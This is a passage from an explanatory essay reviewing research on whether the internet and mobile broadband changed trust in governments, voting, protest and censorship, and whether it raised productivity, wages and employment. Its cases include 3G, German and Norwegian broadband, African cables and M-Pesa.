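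Operators tend to build first in richer and busier places, so simply comparing covered regions with uncovered ones would be misleading. The researchers instead compared how confidence in the government changed in each. For example, if confidence falls from 51% to 43% in a region that gets full 3G coverage and from 51% to 49% in one that gets none, 2 points of the fall are attributed to something that affected both regions, and the remaining 6 are the estimated effect of 3G. The study covered 2,232 regions and adjusted for income, unemployment and people's age and education.

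Going from no 3G coverage to full coverage lowered confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points. In the average region, 3G reached another 39% of the population over the decade, which implies a fall of 2.5 points from an average of 51%. The share of people who thought the government corrupt rose by 1.4 points from 77%. The effects were stronger among rural people and weaker among the young. By the study's estimates, the decade's 3G expansion lowered government approval about as much as a 2.2-point rise in unemployment would.

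This method would fail if operators happened to extend 3G to places where the government was already losing support. Several checks suggest that they didn't:

- Coverage in the following year did not predict approval in the current one.
- In 452 regions coverage jumped by more than 50 points within a year. Approval in these regions was steady before the jump and dropped straight after it.
- The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, went with slightly higher approval.
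- 3G had no effect on people's satisfaction with their lives or their confidence in the local police, whom they can judge without a phone.

The researchers also used lightning as a natural experiment. Lightning causes power surges that damage equipment, so 3G spread more slowly in stormy regions, especially in poor countries. Since lightning has no obvious link to a government's popularity, differences in approval between stormier and calmer regions probably come from 3G. This method also found that 3G lowered approval, but the effect was about two and a half times as large as in the ordinary comparison for the same poorer countries. That is probably too large to take literally, because if only the owner of each phone saw the criticism, more than 100% of the people it reached would have had to change their minds. The researchers answer that one phone in a village can inform many people, which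 is plausible, but the smaller estimate is safer to rely on.

### Did people learn something true?

A fall in approval could mean that people had learned the truth about their government, or that they were reading lies about it. Guriev and colleagues have good evidence that many people were learning the truth. 3G got more people online whether or not the government censored the internet, but it lowered approval only where the government did not. So what people read or watched must have mattered, rather than the phone itself. The effect was strongest where the government controlled the press but not the internet.

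The effect also varied with how the government behaved. The researchers ranked 104 countries using an index of corruption incidents drawn from analysts' reports to investors, not from public opinion. In the eight least corrupt countries, among them Denmark, Japan and Switzerland, 3G raised approval. The gain disappeared when the group was widened to include the United States, which ranks fourteenth. Corruption incidents also did more damage to a government's reputation where people could read about them. When the index rose by a typical amount, the share of people who thought their government was clean fell by 2.9 points in regions with full 3G coverage. It fell by 0.4 points in regions without it, which could be chance.

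In April 2016 journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked records of secret offshore companies that implicated many officials. Outside the poorest countries, the leak widened the gap in perceived corruption between regions with and without 3G, most of all where the records revealed many such companies. In March 2017 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted a 50-minute film on YouTube about the corruption of Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev. No Russian television channel mentioned the film, but it eventually had 35 million views. Within a month of its release, Medvedev's approval had fallen by 10 points, which had never happened to him before, and it did not recover.

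False news spread by the same route. The researchers describe how Jair Bolsonaro's campaign sent false stories through WhatsApp before Brazil's 2018 election, but they say they had no data to test how much of the average effect came from false news.

### Who gained when European governments lost votes

In Europe the researchers could check whether people who lost confidence also voted differently. They used 102 parliamentary elections held in 33 countries between 2007 and 2018, as coverage in the average district rose from 37% to 90%.

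| Party | Average share of the vote | Change from a decade of 3G growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party | 30% | −4.7 points |
| Right-wing populists | 13.6% | +4.6 points |
| Left-wing populists | 6.5% | +3.6 points |
| All populists | 26% | +6.1 points |

Neither green parties nor the non-populist opposition as a whole made gains. Turnout fell by 2 percentage points. The populists' share of all registered voters rose by 2.5 points, so some of their gain came from other parties' supporters staying at home. Populists already in government also lost votes because of 3G.

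These European results are weaker evidence than the worldwide ones. The lightning method doesn't work in Europe, where operators can afford to protect their equipment. The comparison also relies partly on differences between countries during a decade of debt crisis and large refugee arrivals, and although the researchers allowed for unemployment and incomes, they could not allow for everything. It is also odd that governments lost nearly 5 points at the polls when, in Gallup's surveys, 3G had almost no effect on approval of government in Europe as a whole and lowered it only among rural residents. Perhaps 3G helped populist parties more directly, for instance by letting them reach voters without going through newspapers. Guriev and colleagues raise that possibility but leave the explanation to others.

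### Is falling approval a loss for democracy?

Approval is a poor measure of democracy, since a dictator who controls the news can be very popular. A better test is whether people's opinion of their government has become more accurate. By that test, most of 3G's effects outside Europe look like gains. Zuckerberg promised "more accountability for officials", and people with 3G did judge corrupt governments more harshly and clean ones more kindly.

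On average, 3G lowered people's opinion of their governments. If people had started out with a fair picture, good and bad surprises would have roughly cancelled out, so either the controlled press had made governments look better than they were or the internet makes them look worse than they are. The effect was stronger under press censorship, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out some slant online. In the more corrupt countries, 3G convinced people that the government was corrupt even in years when analysts had recorded no incidents. The researchers think the analysts missed some incidents, and they are probably right, but general cynicism would produce the same figures.

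The other objection is that respondents with 3G also had less confidence in the courts and the honesty of elections. Anger at a corrupt minister does some good if it leads voters to replace the minister. Losing faith in the courts or the vote count is more dangerous, because people who no longer believe in elections have less reason to accept the result or to take part. If the elections really are rigged, though, people are better off knowing.

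A fall in approval of the government is good news in a country like Malaysia, where the ruling coalition controlled the newspapers but had promised foreign investors in the 1990s that it wouldn't censor the internet. According to the economist Luke Miner (2015), high-speed internet then helped to end the coalition's forty-year monopoly on power. The result is much harder to call an improvement in Europe, where voters already had a free press and only the populists gained.

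### Protest without the internet, and with it

Diamond's argument about crowds has held up well, and it applies to mobile phones as much as to the internet. In their own *Liberation Technology* (2020), the economists Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei matched 2G coverage across Africa with records of protests from 1998 to 2012, and were the first to use lightning to separate cause from correlation. Coverage made protests more common during economic downturns but made little difference in good years. Phones help people who already have a grievance find each other, but they don't create the grievance. Yet 2G did not lower governments' general approval. Protesters are a small, determined minority who seek out information, and text messages are enough for them.

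In Russia, Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, the country's equivalent of Facebook, in *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020). Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 among fellow students at St Petersburg State University, who invited friends from home. Cities that happened to have sent students there in Durov's years took up VK sooner than cities whose students had attended a little earlier or later. When Russians protested against electoral fraud in December 2011, a city with 10% more VK users was 4.6% more likely to have a protest, and about 19% more people took part.

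VK seems to have done this by making it easier to arrange a time and place. It did not turn people against the government. Support for the regime was somewhat higher where more people used VK, which fits Morozov's argument better than Diamond's. Vladimir Putin won the presidential election three months later, and by 2014 Durov had lost control of VK to shareholders friendly to the Kremlin.

Some protest movements that grew up online have succeeded, though Tufekci would have expected them to fade. In 2022 Sri Lankans who had organised largely through social media drove out their president, and two years later they elected a government that began to tackle corruption. In 2025 young people in Madagascar organised in much the same way, and army officers took power. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) scores countries out of 100 on political rights and civil liberties, and for 2025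 Sri Lanka gained 5 points and Madagascar lost 5. Phones helped to bring people into the street in both countries, but the outcome depended on the army, the courts and whether anyone held an election, roughly as Diamond said in 2010.

### Broadband and the ballot box

Gore expected citizens to take a larger part in decisions, and voting is the most basic way to do that. In Western Europe, early broadband lowered turnout. *E-lections* (2014), by Oliver Falck, Robert Gold and Stephan Heblich, compares places in Germany that could and could not get broadband in the 2000s. Households too far from their telephone exchange could not get it over the old copper wires, and engineers had chosen the exchange sites decades earlier for reasons unrelated to elections. Turnout was slightly lower where broadband was available, and no party gained from it.

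Alessandro Gavazza, Mattia Nardotto and Tommaso Valletti found the same for British local elections in *Internet and Politics* (2019). The internet had drawn people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more news, and turnout fell most among the young and the less educated. They also found signs that councils in areas with more broadband spent less, particularly on services that less educated people use. If that is right, people who stopped voting also lost spending on services they used, though Gavazza and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

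In Italy, too, broadband lowered turnout in parliamentary elections from 1996 to 2008, according to Filipe Campante, Ruben Durante and Francesco Sobbrio in *Politics 2.0* (2018). Over the same period it raised turnout in referendums and helped local protest groups form online. After 2008 those groups joined to become the Five Star Movement, a populist party that campaigned against the political establishment, and the loss of turnout largely disappeared. Some of the people who had stopped voting seem to have returned once there was a party they liked.

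This seems at odds with the review, which mostly linked digital media to more participation. The difference is probably because Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues counted a wide range of activities, from sharing a political message to protesting under an oppressive regime. A person can share many more political messages and still not vote. The European studies also mostly date from a time when people went online from desktop computers and most voters had not yet joined a social network. But turnout also fell by 2 points with the arrival of 3G, which suggests that the problem continued after that period.

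### Did the guard posts fall?

Barlow and Clinton both expected China's guard posts on the internet to fail. They have now stood for a quarter of a century.

Free access to foreign news sites, which the Chinese government blocks, did little by itself to make university students in Beijing read them, according to *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang studied about 1,800 students and gave some of them free software for 18 months that opened the blocked internet. Nearly half of these students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news. Chen and Yang then encouraged some students for a few months with quizzes that paid for correct answers about foreign news reports. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned about events that the state press had suppressed, trusted the government less and became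 more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. They told their classmates fairly little of what they had learned.

Censors therefore don't need a perfect firewall. As Morozov had argued, most people will not bypass it if they have no idea what it blocks and the sites they can already reach keep them amused. The experiment also gives the optimists some support, because the students did change their minds once they had read uncensored news. But they attended good universities in Beijing, and a farmer in Gansu might have reacted differently. The firewall was also easier to bypass at the time of the experiment than it is now.

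It also helps to explain why, in the 3G study, governments that censored the internet lost no approval when 3G arrived. They may have blocked the damaging material, or their citizens may not have looked for it. Both probably happened in China.

Other governments use cruder methods. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports the latest findings from Freedom House, the American organisation that also scores countries on political rights. Freedom House found that internet freedom had declined for the sixteenth consecutive year. Iran imposed the longest nationwide shutdown the organisation has ever recorded, and the Russian government tightened its control over internet providers. Only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House considers free online. Shutdowns are expensive for the governments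 that order them, because banks and shops also need the network. That may partly support Clinton's argument, but his prediction that liberty would spread in China was wrong.

### Why a worldwide decline proves little about the internet

Democracy has been declining for about as long as most people have been online. In every year since 2006, more countries' Freedom House scores have fallen than risen, and in 2025, 54 fell and 35 rose. The share of the world's people living in countries that Freedom House rates Free has dropped from 46% to 21%, according to its *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

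The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which scores countries separately, reports similar findings. According to a summary of its latest report by WEXFO (2026), a Norwegian forum on free expression, there are now 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and 74% of people live in autocracies. Democracy for the average citizen is back at its 1978 level. The V-Dem Institute (2026) reports that six of the ten countries it newly classed as moving towards autocracy are in Europe and North America, and lists Italy, Britain and the United States among the backsliders.

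In 2020 Freedom House moved India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, from Free to Partly Free. That one decision accounts for about 18 of the 25 points by which the share of people in Free countries fell. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free throughout. The main change was among countries rated Partly Free in 2005, of which 19 became Not Free and nine became Free and have remained so.

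The dates don't fit very well with the idea that the internet caused these trends. Only about one person in six was online when the decline began, and in 2007 mobile broadband had barely started. Democracy had been spreading through the 1990s, while rich countries were going online. Freedom House attributes the largest declines to wars, coups, repression by authoritarian regimes, and elected leaders who weaken the institutions that constrain them, all of which are much older than the internet. According to Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, who leads the V-Dem team, observes that the present wave of autocratisation is slower and less violent than those of the twentieth century, which came before widespread internet access.

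A better objection is that there is nothing to compare the trend with. Nearly every country got the internet in the same decades, including Denmark, which is as free as ever, and Burkina Faso, which now has a military government. Well-connected countries have kept their freedoms better than poorly connected ones, but they are also richer, and rich democracies seldom collapsed even before the internet.

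The natural experiments don't settle the question, because they compare regions or people within the same country. If mobile internet let the police track every activist in a country, regions with and without 3G would lose the same freedom at the same time, so comparing them would show no effect. The comparison would also miss a national benefit, such as ministers across the country stealing less because they fear being filmed, since people in regions without coverage would gain too. These studies are good evidence of how access affects the opinions and votes of those who get it, but much weaker evidence of how it affects a whole political system.

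The internet can also lower the scores without harming anyone's opinions. Media freedom and personal expression are among the rights that have declined most since 2005, and a government that jails people for what they post loses points. In 1990 most of those people had no way to publish anything, so the government had no reason to jail them. Some of the measured decline is probably a reaction by rulers to what Diamond hoped for, and in those cases the prisoners had more of a voice before their arrest than their parents did.

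## Did the internet raise output and pay?

The internet's effect is as hard to pick out in national output figures as in national democracy scores. But Gore's promise of "hundreds of billions of dollars" of extra growth was about national totals, so they are a fair place to start. The United States has the longest record, as its government has measured productivity, or output per hour worked, since 1947.

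### The American record

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet productivity growth had slowed sharply after 1973. Economists called this the productivity paradox. Growth sped up from 1995, as web browsers reached the public, and for a while the internet seemed to have ended the paradox. After 2004 productivity growth fell by more than half.

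In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), the economist Chad Syverson calculated the growth rates up to 2015 from official data. The later rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The last column of the table shows how much an hour of work that starts out producing $60 of goods and services would produce after twenty years of growth at each rate.

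| Period | Productivity growth per year | $60 of hourly output after twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | $102 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% | $81 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | $104 |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | $78 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% | $81 |
| End of 2019 to autumn 2026 | 2.3% | $95 |

Output per hour that grows 2.3% a year instead of 1.3% is 22% higher after twenty years, a difference of $17 an hour. For someone who works 1,800 hours a year, that is about $30,000 of extra output each year, though the worker may not receive it.

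Syverson cites work by John Fernald, and by David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who trace both the productivity boom of 1995–2004 and its end to the making and use of information technology. Fernald also found that the slowdown began before the recession of 2008, so the recession can't have started it. If productivity had kept growing at 1.5% a year after 1994, American business would have produced roughly $1 trillion less in 2004 than it did. Gore's figure would look about right if the internet accounted for only a quarter of that difference.

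Nobody knows whether the internet raised output and pay. Much of the boom came from shops, warehouses and the factories that made computer chips, which improved very quickly in those years. The consulting firm McKinsey concluded in 2001 that Walmart's better management explained much of the gain in general retailing, as rivals copied how it ran its stores and deliveries. Walmart used computers heavily, but it had started doing so long before the web.

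Productivity has grown clearly faster since the end of 2019 than in the previous twelve years, and slightly faster than its 2.2% average since 1947. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Figures for a single quarter are unreliable, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated 3.6% for that one. The bureau also revises the longer trend as better data arrive. In March 2026 it raised its figure for growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, after finding that Americans had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

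Pay has recently grown more slowly than output per hour. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while hourly compensation adjusted for consumer prices rose by 0.7%. Some of that gap may come from the choice of prices, as in the dispute between Crafts and Allen, because American businesses sell software and machinery as well as consumer goods.

### Was the computer a smaller invention than the flush toilet?

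The slowdown did not surprise Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric light, running water and the car, changed almost everything people did at home and at work. In his view, digital technology mainly changed entertainment, communication and information, while people still eat, dress, travel and heat their homes much as they did in 1970.

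Gordon supports this with figures for growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by extra hours, better-educated workers or additional equipment. Economists use it as a rough measure of the effect of new technology and better organisation. Gordon estimates that this productivity grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970, 1.03% a year in the internet boom of 1994 to 2004, and 0.40% a year in the following decade. On this view the boom was a one-off gain from changes such as replacing paper files with screens and installing barcode scanners in shops. Most firms had made these changes by about 2005, and a clerk's working day has changed little since.

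Gordon also liked to ask audiences whether they would rather keep the electronic devices of 2002, along with running water and indoor toilets, or have everything invented since 2002 but carry their water in from outside. Nearly everyone chose the first option. This is a good response to inflated claims about smartphones, but it doesn't show that recent inventions are minor. Most people would give up electricity before water too, and nobody concludes that electricity was unimportant. The choice also compares ten years of gadgets with plumbing that cities took generations to build.

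Gordon expected output per hour to grow by about 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. Since 2019 the official growth rate has been nearly twice that, on a slightly different measure. So far the forecast looks too gloomy, but the boom that began in 1995 faded after ten years, and the present one, which has lasted seven, could too. Syverson replied to Gordon that the gains from electricity and the petrol engine also came in several waves, so there was no reason to assume that computers would produce only one.

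### Could the missing output be hiding?

Other economists thought the slowdown was partly a measurement error. Someone who once bought a camera, film, road maps and an encyclopaedia can now use a phone instead. The statistics record the lower spending on cameras and maps but miss most of the benefit, because the photographs and directions are free. If products like these became widespread after 2004, true productivity growth might not have slowed at all.

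Syverson estimated that American output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion, or 15%, higher if productivity had kept growing after 2004 at its earlier pace. That is $8,400 per person. For unrecorded benefits from phones and free websites to explain the gap, they would have to be worth $8,400 more per person in 2015 than in 2004, since some benefits already went unrecorded in 2004.

Productivity growth fell in all 30 rich countries that Syverson examined except Spain. Average growth fell from 2.58% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.38% in the next decade. The size of the fall was unrelated to the share of households with broadband or the size of the country's technology industries. If unrecorded digital products had caused the apparent slowdown, it should have been worst in the countries that use or make the most digital technology.

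Syverson then collected other economists' estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access. Most were below $150 billion a year. The highest by far treated time spent online as spending. Even when Syverson valued that time generously, the gain since 2004 was $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output. Counting all of it as output would raise productivity growth after 2004 from 1.3% to about 1.8% a year, still a full percentage point below growth during the boom.

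A third calculation starts from the industries that make digital products, including software, telecoms, computers and the media. Their measured real output grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015. Actual growth would have had to be about 380% to account for the whole $2.7 trillion, so official statisticians would have missed most of the growth in the industries where they look for it.

The last test compares national income with national output. When companies pay engineers to build products they then give away, the engineers' wages should count in income while the products are missing from output. US income has exceeded output, but the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

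Syverson did not think any one of these tests settled the matter. Together they make it very unlikely that the slowdown was mostly a measurement error, though a smaller error remains possible, and free services could be worth a lot to users without explaining the slowdown. Two years later, in the talk *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?*, Syverson (2018) added the possibility that the benefits of technology are real but concentrated, and that companies waste much of them fighting over who gets them. For example, if two shoe shops each hire a specialist to outbid the other for the top place in search results, they sell the same number of shoes as before but employ two more people.

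### Which workers got the raise?

Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2009), in *The Internet and Local Wages*, examined whether gains were concentrated in particular parts of the United States. Optimists in the 1990s expected the internet to help remote places most, since a firm in rural Iowa could now reach customers in New York. The economists compared wage growth between 1995 and 2000 in more than 3,000 counties with the local use of "advanced" internet technology. This meant systems for sharing databases or managing stock with suppliers, which need skilled staff. It excluded email and web browsing, which nearly every large business had.

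Advanced internet use was associated with much faster wage growth in 163 counties and had no relationship with wage growth in the others. Each of the 163 had more than 150,000 people in 1990 and already ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the share of firms in industries that rely on computers. *The Internet Is Everywhere, but the Payoff Is Not*, the economists' summary of their research in Communications of the ACM, reports that average wages rose by 28% in these counties and by 20% elsewhere. At those rates, a worker earning $30,000 in 1995 would have earned $38,400 in 2000 in one of the 163 counties and $36,000 elsewhere. The internet accounted for more than half of the $2,400 difference.

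The 6% in this finding is a share of counties, though people often quote it as the share of Americans who benefited. The 163 counties had at least 150,000 people each, so together they held at least 24 million, about a tenth of the population in 1990. The true figure must be much higher, since the largest counties have millions each.

Whether the internet caused the extra growth is less certain. The timing supports the idea, because the favoured counties began to pull ahead in 1996, just after businesses started to go online. The result also held when Forman and colleagues allowed for many other differences between counties. But the stock-market boom took off in the same years and enriched many of the same cities. The researchers also had only average wages for each county, so they could not tell whether cleaners in Manhattan gained along with programmers. Five years is also a short time,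 and companies in poorer places might have learned to use the technology later, although the researchers found no sign of this by 2000.

A Norwegian study has data on individual workers, so it can separate broadband's effects on skilled and unskilled workers. In the 2000s the Norwegian government paid for broadband access points across the country, but its budget was limited, so some places got them years before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) used these delays as a natural experiment. Once broadband reached a place, skilled workers in its firms became more productive and earned more, while unskilled workers became less productive and did worse. The researchers attribute this to broadband helping people with tasks that need judgement, such as analysing a market or designing a product, and taking over routine ones, such as passing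 on orders and filing records.

Norwegian unions and employers bargain over wages nationally, which makes it hard for a firm to cut pay. A similar change in demand could harm unskilled workers more in a country with weaker unions. Gore had promised educated workers "well-paying jobs", and educated workers in Norway and the richest American counties got them.

### How much did automation change American pay?

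Broadband is one of many technologies that replace routine work, and most of the others are older than the web. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo estimated that automation as a whole accounts for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by age, sex, education, race and country of birth. They estimated how much of each group's work in 1980 was routine jobs in industries that later automated. Men who left school early and worked on car assembly lines lost many of their tasks to machines, while women with postgraduate degrees who taught in universities lost almost none. They then compared these losses with the change in each group's wages by 2016. When a group lost an extra 10% of its tasks, its wages fell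 by about 16% relative to other groups. They estimate that automation cut the real wages of men without a high-school diploma by almost 9%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also give a reason why automation can change wages a great deal and productivity very little. A supermarket that installs self-checkout machines needs fewer cashiers, whose wages fall as they look for other work. But if the machines cost nearly as much as the cashiers did, the shop saves only a few cents on each customer and its prices hardly change. An economy that adopts many machines of this kind would have slow productivity growth and high inequality, as the United States did after 2004.

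Critics of the estimate have focused on how Acemoglu and Restrepo identify automation, which they infer partly from a fall in the share of an industry's income that goes to workers. That share can also fall because a few companies dominate the industry and raise their prices, or because firms move jobs abroad. In response, Acemoglu and Restrepo allowed for imports and market power, and checked their measure against spending on robots, specialised machinery and software. Their result held up, though no such check can be complete.

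More seriously, the estimate covers only differences between groups. A corporate lawyer and a schoolteacher who are both white American-born men of 45 with postgraduate degrees belong to the same group, so the estimate leaves out the widening gap between their pay. Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, argues that automation does not explain why the very highest earners have pulled away from everyone else, including most graduates, in recent decades. He blames weaker unions, a low minimum wage and long spells of high unemployment.

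The timing is also a problem. David Card and John DiNardo pointed out in 2002 that American wage inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when inflation was eroding the federal minimum wage, and much less in the 1990s, when computers were spreading faster. The 50% to 70% estimate is therefore plausible as an account of why some kinds of worker fell behind others, but it is a poor guide to how much of all American inequality machines caused. It is an even poorer guide to the internet's share, because routine jobs were declining well before most people had heard of the internet.

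Wage inequality unexpectedly fell for a time after 2020. *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), by David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, reports that within about three years, rapid wage growth at the bottom had undone roughly a third of the rise since 1980 in the gap between high earners (paid more than 90% of workers) and low earners (paid more than only 10%). The pay advantage of college graduates also shrank.

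Autor and co-authors attribute this mainly to competition for workers. When restaurants and warehouses reopened after the pandemic, they could not find enough staff, and unusually many young workers without degrees quit for better-paid jobs. Wages at the bottom rose most in the states with the tightest labour markets. Employers had not removed any software or robots, so low pay must depend partly on how easily workers can leave, as Acemoglu and Johnson would expect.

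The reversal seems to have been fragile. By mid-2025, when the labour market had cooled, wages were again growing more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

### Undersea cables and jobs in Africa

Norway's experience suggests that the internet should do little for the poor in countries where few people have much schooling, but Hjort and Poulsen (2017) found much more hopeful results in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*. Between 2009 and 2012, ten new undersea cables from Europe reached the coast of Africa and made the internet there far faster. Hjort and Poulsen compared people who lived beside their country's main fibre-optic lines with people a few kilometres away, before and after the cable arrived.

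In surveys covering 12 countries, the chance that a person near the internet lines had a job rose by 6.9% in one group of countries, 13.2% in another and 3.1% in South Africa. The new jobs were mostly skilled, as in rich countries. But people with only primary schooling gained about as much employment as graduates, and the gains did not come at the expense of people further from the lines. More firms opened in South Africa, and Ethiopian manufacturers became more productive. Satellite photographs also showed brighter lights at night in the connected places, which Hjort and Poulsen took as evidence of higher incomes.

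These results became the standard evidence that the internet helps poor workers, but they have not held up well. Roodman (2024), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, re-examined the maps. Hjort and Poulsen had counted people as connected if they lived within about 560 metres of a fibre line. Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, saw no technical reason for that distance. In 2012 Africa had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions and 2 million wired ones, and a phone mast reaches much further than 560 metres.

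A fibre cable can also pass a village on its way between two cities without serving it. Roodman calls such places "digital flyover country". The surveys did not record where people lived precisely enough to show who was within such a narrow band around a cable, and one of them shifted its locations by kilometres to protect people's privacy. In another survey, places that Hjort and Poulsen had marked as connected had less 3G coverage in 2014 than places they had marked as unconnected.

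When Roodman drew wider zones that matched the actual coverage better, the estimated average effect on employment fell from 3.6 percentage points to about 0.4 or 0.5. Given the uncertainty in the data, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of nearly two. Most of the increase in night lights came from a change of satellite between 2009 and 2010. An earlier study, Sangnier's *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)* (2023), reproduced most of the original results, but it used the original files and therefore the zones that Roodman disputes.

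Other research makes it unlikely that the effect is zero everywhere. Hjort and Tian (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Internet Connectivity in Developing Countries*, reviewed 153 studies and judged the effects sizable in many places, though not all. Hjort has a stake in that conclusion, but the review covers several studies that do not depend on the disputed maps:

- In 14 poorer countries, Gaurav Chiplunkar and Pinelopi Goldberg estimated that extending 3G to another 10% of people raised the employment rate by 2.1 points. They relied on lightning, which also gave the larger of the two estimates in the research on trust in government, so this figure may be too high.
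- In Brazil broadband raised wages by 2.2% on average, with bigger gains for people in senior jobs.
- In the rural Philippines researchers chose by lot which places got phone masts. They found large benefits, above all for the self-employed and for people who travel away for work.

The Philippine experiment deserves the most weight, because only there did a lottery decide who got coverage.

None of this means that the internet explains the fall in absolute poverty, from more than 40% of the world's people in the early 1980s to less than 10% now. As Hjort and Tian point out, growth sped up across much of the developing world in the 1980s and 1990s, before many people there were online.

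### M-Pesa

The best-known success in a poor country came from a much simpler technology than broadband. In 2007 the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, which turns a basic mobile phone into something like a bank account. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's phone. The customer can then send the money by phone to a relative in a distant village, who collects cash from an agent there. Before M-Pesa, many Kenyans working in the city sent money home with a bus driver or carried it themselves.

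Tavneet Suri and William Jack surveyed Kenyan households over several years to study M-Pesa, a mobile money service. In a 2014 paper, they found that families without M-Pesa cut their spending by about 7% after a sudden loss, such as an illness or a failed harvest. Families who used it did not have to cut back, because friends and relatives could send small sums quickly and cheaply. In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), they compared households where many M-Pesa agents had opened nearby with households where few had. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, about 2% of all households in Kenya, out of extreme poverty. Families headed by women gained most, and some 185,000 women had moved from farming into business as their main occupation.

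Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere disputed these findings in 2019. They objected that Suri and Jack counted the women who started small businesses but not the many small businesses that fail, or the existing traders who lost customers to the new ones. They also thought Suri and Jack had overlooked the debts people ran up through phone lending, which M-Pesa made easy, and the fees that went to Safaricom and its foreign shareholders. The objection about displaced traders is a good one, and the household surveys could not fully settle it. The finding about sudden losses is harder to dispute, because there is an obvious reason why cheap transfers would help and because it comes from comparing the same families in good and bad times.

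Both sides were arguing about a phone service. M-Pesa began on text-message technology, and a farmer could use it without ever going online. Hjort and Tian include mobile money in their review because today's systems run on internet infrastructure, but crediting the internet with what M-Pesa did between 2007 and 2014 is generous.

### The World Bank's digital dividends

The World Bank concluded in its *World Development Report 2016*, subtitled *Digital Dividends*, that the broader benefits of digital technology, namely faster growth, more jobs and better public services, had fallen short. By then, more households in developing countries had a mobile phone than had electricity or clean water, but about 60% of the world's people were still offline. Productivity growth had slowed, inequality had risen in many countries, and governments had used the internet to control people as well as to serve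 them.

The Bank's explanation was that countries had invested in the technology but neglected what it called the "analog complements", meaning rules that let new firms compete, workers with the skills to use the technology, and governments that answer to citizens. An online tax system does little to curb corruption if an official can still delete an entry for a bribe. This explanation fits the findings on American counties and Norwegian firms, where the gains went to places and people who already had the skills. It also helps explain why laying a cable past a village might change nothing there.

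The advice is harder to apply than it sounds, because a country that already had good schools, open markets and honest officials would be doing well without the internet. The Bank's explanation is also difficult to prove wrong, since its defenders can blame any disappointment on a missing complement. M-Pesa only partly fits the explanation. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom start the service in 2007, before the country had a law on mobile money, and one company soon dominated the market. Most Kenyans who took up the service already knew how to send a text message, so they didn't need new skills.

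## What are free online services worth to the people who use them?

A Kenyan who sends money home by M-Pesa pays Safaricom a fee, so the transfer must be worth at least that much to the sender. Economists normally start from a price like this, but Google and Wikipedia charge nothing for a search or an article. Economists have therefore had to find another way to learn whether people would give up these services for very little money.

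### Why a free service barely appears in GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, adds up what buyers pay for finished goods and services. Statisticians multiply each quantity by its price, so online searches with a price of zero add nothing to the total, even if people make a billion of them.

GDP can fall when phones replace separate cameras, as Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) explain in *GDP-B*. Suppose someone buys a $200 camera and a $300 phone one year, and the next year buys only a $300 phone with an equally good camera built in. GDP falls by $200, although the buyer has lost nothing. If the buyer spends the $200 on a holiday, GDP recovers but still doesn't include the value of the phone's camera. Statisticians can correct for this by treating the improvement in the phone as a price cut, but the United States began doing so for phones only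 in 2018.

Advertising pays for many free services, but it brings little of their value into GDP. GDP counts the cost of an advertisement only through the price of whatever it helps to sell, and advertisers pay for the number of people who see it, regardless of how much those people enjoy the video it interrupts. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so none of its value enters GDP this way.

### Paying people to stop

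When a service is free, the consumer surplus is its full value to the user. Economists can estimate this by asking how much money people would accept to give the service up. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) found that the median American user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month.

People can name any sum when nothing depends on their answer, so the researchers made some of the answers count. In the experiments used for *GDP-B*, they made each of 2,885 American Facebook users one offer, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off Facebook for a month. They said they would pick one participant in 200 at random and carry out that person's choice. Anyone picked who had accepted the offer lost access to Facebook, and was paid only after the researchers checked that they had stayed off it for 30 days.

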